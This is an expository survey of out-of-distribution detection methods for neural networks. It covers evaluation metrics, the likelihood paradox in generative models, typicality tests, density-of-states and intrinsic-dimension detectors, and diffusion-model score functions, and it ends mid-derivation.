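# Typicality and local curvature scores for out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

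## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because a neural network has no built-in way to decline an input. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten categories will also put an X-ray into one of the ten, often with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the network, computes a number for each input (the detection score) and flags the input when that number crosses a threshold. Depending on the application, the system may then call in a person, steer towards a safe state or abstain, as *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes.

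Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some summarise the whole training set by its average and spread, then measure how far a new input lies from that summary. Others examine only the area around the input, measuring how steeply the probability of the data changes there, how sharply the network's error curves, or how close the nearest training examples are. Related fields include anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that these fields had developed largely separately despite sharing most of their ideas.

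### Familiar and unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways the distributions can differ. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when noise is added or cartoons replace photographs. Semantic shift introduces classes the network has never seen and so cannot label correctly.

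Benchmarks mostly count only semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used test suite, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a network trained to recognise dogs. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if it shows no object from any training class, even in the background. In practice, "OOD" tends to mean "shows something the network has no label for", which is narrower than the statistical definition. A detector that flags the blurry dog is therefore wrong by the benchmark's definition, though right by the statistical one. Rarity alone does not make an input OOD, since an unusual photograph of a truck may lie in a low-density region of the training distribution and still belong to it.

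OOD inputs are also classed as near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on whether their content resembles the training data. In the standard example, the training data is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. It has a hundred different classes, but its photographs come from the same larger collection and some of the classes are similar. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) note in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks while CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. SVHN, a set of house-number digits, is far-OOD.

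That kind of sorting doesn't work well for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover a good part of what people photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped ImageNet's OOD test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" in this grouping means something closer to "hard for the detectors of 2023", so detectors can be expected to do worse on the near sets.

Text classifiers have the same problem. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant, now usually called CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 known intents, and 1,200 that match none of them. For example, "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" is in scope, while "What's the extended zipcode for my address" is out of scope, even though a similar customer might ask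 it in the same tone. The best classifier they tried labelled over 96% of in-scope queries correctly, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones, even when trained on examples of them. Larson and colleagues also point out that missing an out-of-scope query is worse than wrongly flagging an in-scope one, because the user gets a completely wrong answer rather than a request to try again.

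### What there is to measure

In a classifier, the layers before the last one turn the input into a feature vector, h, typically of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer turns h into logits, one raw number per class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. The classes share all of the probability, so none is left for "none of these". The simplest detector takes the largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

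The gradient of a function lists its slopes, one for each variable. The Hessian is the square table of the function's second derivatives, which describe its curvature, or how those slopes change. The trace of a square table is the sum of its diagonal entries, so the trace of a Hessian is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes. For the function x² + 3y², the gradient is (2x, 6y), the Hessian has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the trace is 8. A covariance is a table of how much each feature varies across the training data and how the features vary together.

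### Three meanings of "local"

The literature applies the word "local" to three quite different measurements.

A probability density, p(x), measures how concentrated the training data are around a point x. A detector can compute the slope and curvature of log p at the input. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) leave the main network unchanged, train a small generative model on its feature vectors, and use that model to compute the slope and curvature. They take these derivatives with respect to the point being tested to judge whether it is typical, meaning that it lies in the region that holds nearly all the probability.

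Another concerns the loss, the number that training drives down and that measures how bad the network's answer is. Here the input stays fixed and the weights move. If a small change to the trained weights would change the loss on this input a great deal, the loss is sharply curved. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this curvature on image classifiers and found it larger for OOD inputs than for ID ones. The neighbourhood in question is a neighbourhood of weight settings, and no other input enters into it. (To save computation, their detector itself uses curvature with respect to the feature vector, a further variation.)

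The remaining meaning doesn't involve derivatives. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training feature vectors and measures the distance from a new one to its k-th nearest neighbour, for some chosen k, such as 50. This is the usual form, as given in *MM++* (2026), a study of detectors that work on an already trained network.

The three need not agree. The first and third depend on how the training data are spread out, while the second depends on how the network's loss changes with its weights. "Curvature" refers to the density in the first and the loss in the second, so a result about loss curvature is not evidence about density curvature.

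All three differ from a global summary, which consists of the mean and covariance of the training feature vectors. The best-known detector that uses a global summary is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a mean measured in units of the training data's spread in each direction. The original version computes one mean per class, so it needs class labels. Barkley and colleagues fit a single mean and covariance to unlabelled ID inputs, so their version needs no labels, and neither does the local detector they compare it with.

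What a detector measures is a separate choice from what it compares the measurement with. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors can each use either a feature vector or a parameter gradient, which is the derivative of a loss or output with respect to the weights for one input. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which introduces another gradient-based detector, lists earlier methods of both sorts: one fits class-conditional distributions to gradients and applies a Mahalanobis distance, and another looks for nearest neighbours in gradient space. A detector can therefore judge a local measurement against a global summary. The local method of Barkley and colleagues also does this, since it computes a local slope-and-curvature statistic and then judges the input by how common that value is among ID inputs as a whole.

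### AUROC, FPR95 and the base rate

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs and measure how well its scores separate the two. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

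AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use the name for the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) gives the two versions separate names, and Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers that never state which one they use. FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

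The same paper includes an example of what AUROC can hide. ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, was tested on a CIFAR-10 network. It had a respectable AUROC of 0.90 against SVHN, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepted 51% of the SVHN digits. It accepted 4% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a set of ordinary object photographs that is nominally nearer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN is. A second detector, SNGP, which uses a network built to preserve distances between inputs, accepted 5% of SVHN and 14% of Tiny ImageNet. A dataset can therefore be called "far" because of what its images show and still be hard for a given detector.

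Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, and for anyone who has to act on the flags this matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, 20 of them OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It accepts 95% of the 980 ID inputs and flags the other 49. It lets through 8 of the 20 OOD inputs and flags 12. That makes 61 flags, of which 12 are right, or about one in five. In general, if a fraction π of inputs is OOD and F is the FPR95, the share of correct flags is

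π(1 − F) / [π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)].

If half the inputs were OOD, the same detector would be right 92% of the time. If only 2% were OOD, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 49 false flags for every 20 true ones. Reducing the share of false flags would then require a stricter threshold that accepts more than 95% of ID inputs.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of anomaly detectors for surveillance video, reports that catching 90% of anomalous frames meant a median of about 26,400 false alarms per hour at ten frames a second, or nearly three quarters of all frames. This happened even when training and test footage came from the same dataset. The rarity of anomalies does not fully explain this rate, since the detectors were also weak, but the rate was hard to foresee from the AUROC figures.

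The test sets are also flawed, because some of their supposedly OOD images show objects from in-distribution classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used for ImageNet and found that 59.5% of the clear cases in Places showed an object from an ImageNet class. In SSB-hard, which Zhang and colleagues use as near-OOD data, the figure was 41.6%. A network that correctly recognises oranges in the background of such an image is penalised for its confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that they checked one by one, and OpenOOD v1.5 includes it. Near-OOD results on ImageNet that average NINCO with SSB-hard are still partly affected by the in-distribution objects in SSB-hard.

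### Why no detector is best everywhere

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. ASH, which prunes a network's internal activations, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.78 on ImageNet, ahead of the plain softmax baseline at 0.76. On CIFAR-10 it managed 0.75 and the baseline 0.88. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had reported the same kind of inconsistency in *No True State-of-the-Art?*

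Part of the reason is mathematical. Seleznova and colleagues prove that for any detector and any training distribution, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. Let a and b be the shares of ID and OOD inputs, respectively, that the detector flags. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, the probability of error is ½(1 + a − b). Choose an OOD distribution that falls in the flagged region no more often than the ID data do. Then b ≤ a, so the probability of error is at least one half.

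On its own, this is less damning than it sounds, because the troublesome distribution could just repeat one ordinary training photograph, which a detector can reasonably accept. However, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even when no region can produce both ID and OOD inputs, however many training examples the learner draws. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and some of those pairs put OOD inputs in the gaps between the training points.

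Further assumptions make detection possible. If every OOD input lies more than some known distance τ from the ID region, a nearest-neighbour detector can safely accept anything within τ of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all the ID data. Detection is also possible if the density is smooth enough and the ID and OOD regions do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have such properties. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove several impossibility theorems but note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

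Real networks can lack the features needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and a Mahalanobis detector on the classifier's feature vectors scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In larger networks, keeping only the feature directions most useful for detecting one OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. In their example, directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Picking the right directions requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

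Seleznova and colleagues instead aim to recover the support of the training distribution, meaning the region where its density is above zero, and count everything outside it as OOD. An input's status then no longer depends on which OOD distribution someone has in mind. However, the support may have no boundary. A Gaussian density, for example, is positive everywhere, so no input would count as OOD. Seleznova and colleagues avoid this by taking the ID distribution to cover the inputs that the model can classify correctly, which is sensible for safety but makes the definition depend on more than the training data. A detector fitted only to training data has to set a threshold within the support, at some chosen level of density, distance or curvature.

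## Why can an unfamiliar input have a higher likelihood than the training data?

Unlike a classifier, a generative model fits a density p(x) to the training inputs and can then produce new examples. The fitted density at an input is that input's likelihood. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed the obvious detector, which flags inputs with low likelihood. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop's detector worked on feature vectors of 16 numbers.

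On photographs it can fail completely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts the network so that the training images turn into what looks like Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood of an image is then

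log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the table of derivatives of z with respect to x, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches volume around the image.

Nalisnick and colleagues reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (the same quantity with natural logarithms), so a typical SVHN image had around e^2290 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

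The effect also appeared with other datasets and in two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. Glow trained on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA, and Glow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to clothing. Averaging five models didn't help, and neither would stopping the training early. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN gives lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

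Part of the reason is that SVHN images vary less. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, and when two datasets have the same mean, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is roughly

½ tr[∇² log p · (Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)],

where ∇² log p is the Hessian at the mean and each Σ is a covariance. For a simplified Glow whose stretching factor is the same for every image, the log-density bends downward in all directions. SVHN has the smaller pixel variance in all three colour channels, so the expression comes out positive whatever weights the network has learned. In the phrase of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also raised the likelihood of images just by making them greyer, and images of a single constant colour got the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

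This is a crude approximation, as they acknowledge, but it predicts the direction of the effect. It doesn't explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than the images it does generate.

### Why the most likely point is never drawn

A density must be multiplied by a region's volume to give the probability of landing in that region, and in high dimensions the volume has a very large effect on that probability.

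The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples:

H = −E[log p(X)].

The typical set contains the points whose −log p(x) is within a chosen tolerance ε of its average H, i.e. |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

Take a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 dimensions, as many as a 32×32 colour image has values. At distance r from the centre, −log p(x) is (d/2) log 2π + r²/2, and the entropy is (d/2) log 2π + d/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

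|−log p(x) − H| = ½ |r² − d|.

The gap is zero at r = √3072 ≈ 55.4. At the centre it is 1,536 nats, so the density there is e^1536 times as high as on the shell. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. For a random sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal numbers, which has mean 3,072 and standard deviation 78. About 99.7% of samples therefore lie between radius 53.3 and 57.5.

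Moving halfway to the center, from radius 55.4 to 27.7, multiplies the density by e^1152. But the volume of a thin shell is proportional to r^3071, so the same move divides the shell's volume by 2^3071, or about e^2129. A sample is therefore far less likely to fall in the inner shell, even though the density there is higher.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the same group conjectured that SVHN images may be like the centre of the Gaussian, with high density but almost no chance of being sampled. Under their FashionMNIST model, the all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried, yet the model never generated one. If the conjecture is right, a detector should also flag inputs whose likelihood is too high.

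The Gaussian's coordinates are independent, so −log p(x) is a sum of 3,072 independent terms and varies little relative to its mean. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that mathematicians have proved this kind of concentration only for special classes of distribution, and natural images don't obviously belong to one. One can still define a typical set for them, but it may have to be wide to contain most of the probability.

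(The word has other uses in this literature. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, call feature values typical when they fall in the usual range, and clip the rest. In work on "SVD typicality maps" from 2026, typicality means a density conditional on the class.)

### The typicality test

The 2019 test works on a batch of M inputs and decides about the whole batch at once:

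1. Estimate the entropy H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of size M, with replacement, from ID images held out of training. For each batch, compute the average −log p(x) and record its absolute gap from H.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of those gaps. Nalisnick and colleagues used 50 batches and the 99th percentile.
4. For a new batch, compute the same gap, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

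Step 2 is a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much a statistic varies. Surprisingly, using the training set to estimate the model's entropy in step 1 mostly worked better than using samples from the model itself. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, the test flagged 69% of ten-image batches when it used the training-set estimate and none when it used the estimate from samples. Barkley and colleagues avoid estimating the entropy by using the slope and curvature of log p.

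With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it needed larger batches, flagging 2% of CIFAR-10 batches at M = 2, 20% at M = 10 and 74% at M = 25. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, it flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. The likelihoods of these two datasets overlap heavily. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the low rate to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, which is incorrect because the two have no classes in common.

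Larger batches help because averaging reduces noise. Morningstar and colleagues make this precise. Let p be the true distribution and q the model. The probability that a batch of s genuine inputs falls outside the typical set is at most

(KL(p, q)² + Var[log q(X)] / s) / ε²,

where KL(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits. The variance term shrinks as the batch grows. With a single input it stays at full size, so the tolerance ε has to be wide to avoid false alarms, and a wide tolerance lets more OOD inputs through.

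Batch testing also relies on every input in the batch coming from the same source. If one SVHN image arrives among 24 ordinary ones, averaging divides its effect by 25 but the noise by only 5, so the image is harder to detect than it would be alone. A detector that runs alongside a classifier usually has to score inputs one at a time, using |−log p(x) − H| for each input x.

Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.870 for typicality in that form, using Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Plain likelihood scored 0.064 on the same models, so typicality fixes most of the original failure. On CIFAR-100, typicality scored 0.548 and likelihood 0.520, both too close to chance (0.5) to be of much use.

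An AUROC of 0.064 is informative, because flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would give 0.936. But the reversed rule would miss images of random noise, which have very low likelihoods and which the ordinary rule detects perfectly. It would also fail on a model trained on SVHN. The two-sided test performs somewhat worse than the reversed rule on SVHN, but it doesn't require knowing in advance whether unfamiliar inputs will have higher or lower likelihoods.

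### Inputs whose likelihood happens to match

The typicality test reduces each input to one number, so any OOD input with the right number passes. In the Gaussian example, consider the vector whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are zero. It lies on the shell, so its gap is zero. But a real sample would never have a coordinate as large as 55 or have zeros in all the others.

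The typicality test can fail on real images too. Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as celebrity faces. The average negative log-likelihood of these OOD images was even closer to the estimated entropy than that of new CelebA images. Larger batches don't help in this case, because the average converges to a value the test accepts. The result depends on the model as well as the data. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches at M = 25, while with Glow or a variational autoencoder it flagged all of them.

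Morningstar and colleagues traced the CelebA failure to the formula for a flow's log-likelihood, which is a sum of two terms. CIFAR-10 images had unusual values of both log p(z) and log |det J(x)|, but the differences cancelled in the sum. Their method, Density of States Estimation (DoSE), looks at the terms separately:

1. Compute several statistics for every training image. For Glow these are log p(z), log |det J(x)| and their sum.
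2. For each statistic, estimate how common its different values are, using a kernel density estimate (in effect, a smoothed histogram).
3. For a new input, look up how common each of its values is and add the logarithms. A low total marks the input as OOD.

The method takes its name from statistical physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given energy. It doesn't rely on any single statistic being right, and adding useless ones does little harm. In one experiment with FashionMNIST and MNIST, Morningstar and colleagues added 10,000 statistics of pure noise and the AUROC fell by about 1%. A variant replaces the smoothed histograms with a one-class support vector machine, which accounts for how the statistics vary together by drawing a boundary around their values on the training data.

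For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, DoSE raised the AUROC from typicality's 0.870 to 0.973. For a model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.861, or to 0.949 with the support vector machine. DoSE could still barely detect CIFAR-100.

Those gains shrank when Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the comparison with a newer kind of flow, which turns images into noise continuously instead of through a fixed series of layers. The table gives AUROCs for single images, using the kernel version of DoSE.

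| Measured by | Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
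| Bomatter and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 |

The original paradox still appears in the newer model, with a likelihood AUROC of 0.105. The CelebA results differ so much between the two studies that it would be unwise to treat either as a property of the method. Image preparation matters here. Bomatter and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging leaves a blur that is easy to detect.

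When CIFAR-10 was the training data, the images that typicality rated most anomalous were CIFAR-10's own pictures of simple objects on plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 has a very wide range of likelihoods, including both the highest and the lowest in the test. The Gaussian shell is therefore a poor model of this dataset, and a two-sided limit on likelihood is bound to flag some ordinary photographs.

Their own detector tests whether z looks like Gaussian noise. If the flow is accurate, the 3,072 coordinates of z for an ID image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic compares the sorted coordinates with that distribution, and it would reject the vector with a single coordinate of 55.4. A second uses the power spectrum of z to look for correlations between coordinates. The detection score is whichever of the two is more extreme relative to held-out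 ID images. It reached an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. It gives false alarms on images with plain backgrounds, because the network doesn't fully turn large areas of constant colour into noise.

### Model error and low-dimensional data

None of this settles why the densities are so high. On the typical-set account, even a perfect model could assign high densities to house numbers. They would lie in a region where the true density of CIFAR-10 images is high, but that region would be so small that we would never see them in CIFAR-10.

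In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this explanation and attribute the failure to the model's estimation error. Their argument assumes that the two distributions do not overlap. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so the true density at an SVHN image is zero, and a perfect model would also assign it zero. Glow assigns it a very high density, which is therefore an error. They also prove an impossibility result similar to the one by Seleznova and colleagues.

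The premise can be challenged. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, so the distributions overlap. But this does little to support the typical-set account, because with slight noise the density at an image far from every CIFAR-10 photograph is still extremely small, whereas the models assign such images a higher density than the photographs themselves.

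Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, accept that the distributions don't overlap but don't think poor fit explains the paradox. They found that OOD images can have higher likelihoods than images the model generated itself. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so the paradox can occur without a poor fit. It requires a region with high density but negligible probability, and they explain how one can arise.

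Their example is a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians in three dimensions. The first represents ID data and is shaped like a flat sheet, with spread σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The second represents OOD data and is shaped like a thread, with spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it has a very small share δ of the probability. The thread's peak density exceeds the sheet's whenever ε is less than about σδ. If σ = 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in a billion, the thread's peak density is about 1,000 times the sheet's, even though only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

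The example also suggests why training doesn't remove such a region. Training optimizes the model's average log-likelihood on the training data. Placing a millionth of the probability on a useless thread lowers that average by about a millionth of a nat, far too little for training to correct. The two explanations are closer than they first look, because Kamkari and colleagues agree that the model's density is wrong on the thread but argue that the model can be nearly perfect everywhere else.

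The number of directions in which the data spread out around a point is its local intrinsic dimension, which is two on the sheet and one on the thread. Simple images have a lower dimension than complicated ones because there are fewer ways to vary them while keeping them simple. This explains why the paradox occurs when a model trained on complicated images is given simple ones, but not the reverse. If a model trained on simple images gave high density to a higher-dimensional set of complicated ones, that set would have substantial volume and therefore substantial probability, so the model would start generating complicated images. The difference in dimension doesn't explain why the regions of excessive density include real house numbers. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows mainly learn local patterns and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which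 SVHN and CIFAR-10 share.

For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of directions in which a small change to z makes a noticeable change to the image. For a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, the estimate uses the gradient of the model's learned log-density. Close to a thin sheet of data, this gradient points back towards the sheet. The method adds a little noise to the input many times, counts the independent directions in which the gradients point, and subtracts that count from d. Both methods need a cut-off for "noticeable", which is set by comparison with a simpler estimate from the nearest neighbours of training images.

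An input then counts as in-distribution only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both high. Requiring both raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and from 0.064 to 0.944 for a diffusion model. On CelebA, the flow's AUROC rose from 0.391 to 0.655. In the easier direction, with training on SVHN and testing on CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed at 0.987.

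These figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would perform in practice. Many pairs of thresholds give the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues computed the AUROC from the best pair at each rate. Someone deploying the detector would have to choose a pair without seeing the OOD data. The dimension estimates for diffusion models also differ greatly from those of established methods, though detection only needs them to rank inputs correctly. Bomatter and colleagues consider the calculation for flows too computationally demanding on modern architectures, since it needs the full table of derivatives.

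### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh object to the whole practice of ranking inputs by density. The same image can have many equivalent descriptions, such as pixel values, a JPEG file or any reversible encoding. Whether it is anomalous shouldn't depend on which one we choose. But density does depend on it. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of description, the new density is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

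so density falls wherever f spreads points out and rises wherever f squeezes them together.

Even in one dimension, changing how data are described can reverse which of two points has the higher density. If x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, the points 0.25 and 0.9 have densities 0.5 and 1.8, so 0.25 looks like the anomaly. If the same data are described by z = x³, the density becomes 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is 2.67 at the first point and 0.74 at the second. Now 0.9 looks like the anomaly, although x and z can each be recovered exactly from the other. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so every point has −log p equal to the entropy and passes the typicality test.

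The high-dimensional Gaussian behaves in the same way. If we describe each point by its distance from the centre and a set of angles, the density is zero at the centre and highest near radius 55.4. In those coordinates, the samples fall where the density is high.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible map can give the points almost any pattern of densities by altering just one coordinate. Even for a fixed overall distribution in two or more dimensions, any two points can have their densities swapped by some reversible map that leaves the distribution unchanged. This matters for flows because turning the data into a standard Gaussian doesn't determine which images end up near the centre.

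Although nobody chooses encodings to make a detector fail, Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values already depend on camera settings, processing and resizing that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

The strength of the argument again depends on whether the distributions overlap. A density of zero stays zero under a smooth change of coordinates, so if images of house numbers have zero density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would reject them in every such coordinate system and the argument would not apply to it. Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere, while Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume no overlap, which is the main reason they reach opposite conclusions. The argument still applies to real models, since flows give every image a positive density. Smooth changes of coordinates also preserve the probability of a region and the dimension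 of a smooth surface, which favours Kamkari and colleagues' approach. However, the numerical cut-off they use to count directions depends on the coordinates.

One remedy is to divide the density by a second density that represents anomalies or general background. A change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background, and the results depend heavily on that choice. One version trains the second model on images with randomly altered pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for this version, no better than likelihood alone, and Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.299. Another version uses the size of the compressed image file as the background, on the reasoning that simple images compress well and get inflated likelihoods. Bomatter and colleagues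 found that this version raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.782 on the same pair of datasets, but lowered it from 0.179 to 0.077 when CelebA replaced CIFAR-10 as the training data.

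## How do the slope and curvature of a learned density show whether an input is typical?

The typicality test compares the log-density at an input with an estimate of the entropy. A detector can instead use how the log-density changes around the input. The gradient, u(x) = ∇ log p(x), points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The curvature, κ(x), is minus the trace of the Hessian of log p, so it is positive where the log-density curves downward on average across directions. For any smooth density that falls to zero in all directions, the average of ‖u‖² over samples from that density equals the average of κ. An input where ‖u‖² and κ are far apart may be atypical.

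Computing the slope and curvature of log p requires neither the entropy nor a density that integrates to 1. Multiplying p by a constant adds a constant to log p and leaves its derivatives unchanged.

### How a diffusion model learns the slope

During training, a diffusion model takes an image x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and predicts x from the noisy result y. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is. Call it D(y). Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use a classical result known as Tweedie's formula to connect this prediction to the slope:

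D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y), so u(y) = (D(y) − y) / σ².

Here p_σ is the density of the noisy images. The formula makes intuitive sense because removing noise moves an image towards places where images are more common, which is the direction in which the density increases.

For example, suppose the data are one-dimensional and standard normal and σ = 1. The noisy values y then have variance 2, and the best guess at the clean value is y/2. The formula gives u = y/2 − y = −y/2, which matches the slope of the log-density of a Gaussian with variance 2.

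A single network takes σ as an extra input and learns the slope of the smoothed density at every noise level, but never the slope of the original density. Heavier noise blurs more of the density's fine detail, so the slope at a point reflects a wider neighbourhood. Many image models are denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPMs), which number the noise levels as steps and also scale down the pixel values slightly as they add noise. They usually predict the noise ε rather than the clean image, and u is then −ε/σ.

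The literature calls u the score function or Stein score, which explains the word "score" in the names of several detectors below.

### Why the slope and curvature balance on average

In one dimension u = p′/p, so pu = p′. Integration by parts gives

E[κ] = −∫ p u′ dx = ∫ p′ u dx = ∫ p u² dx = E[u²],

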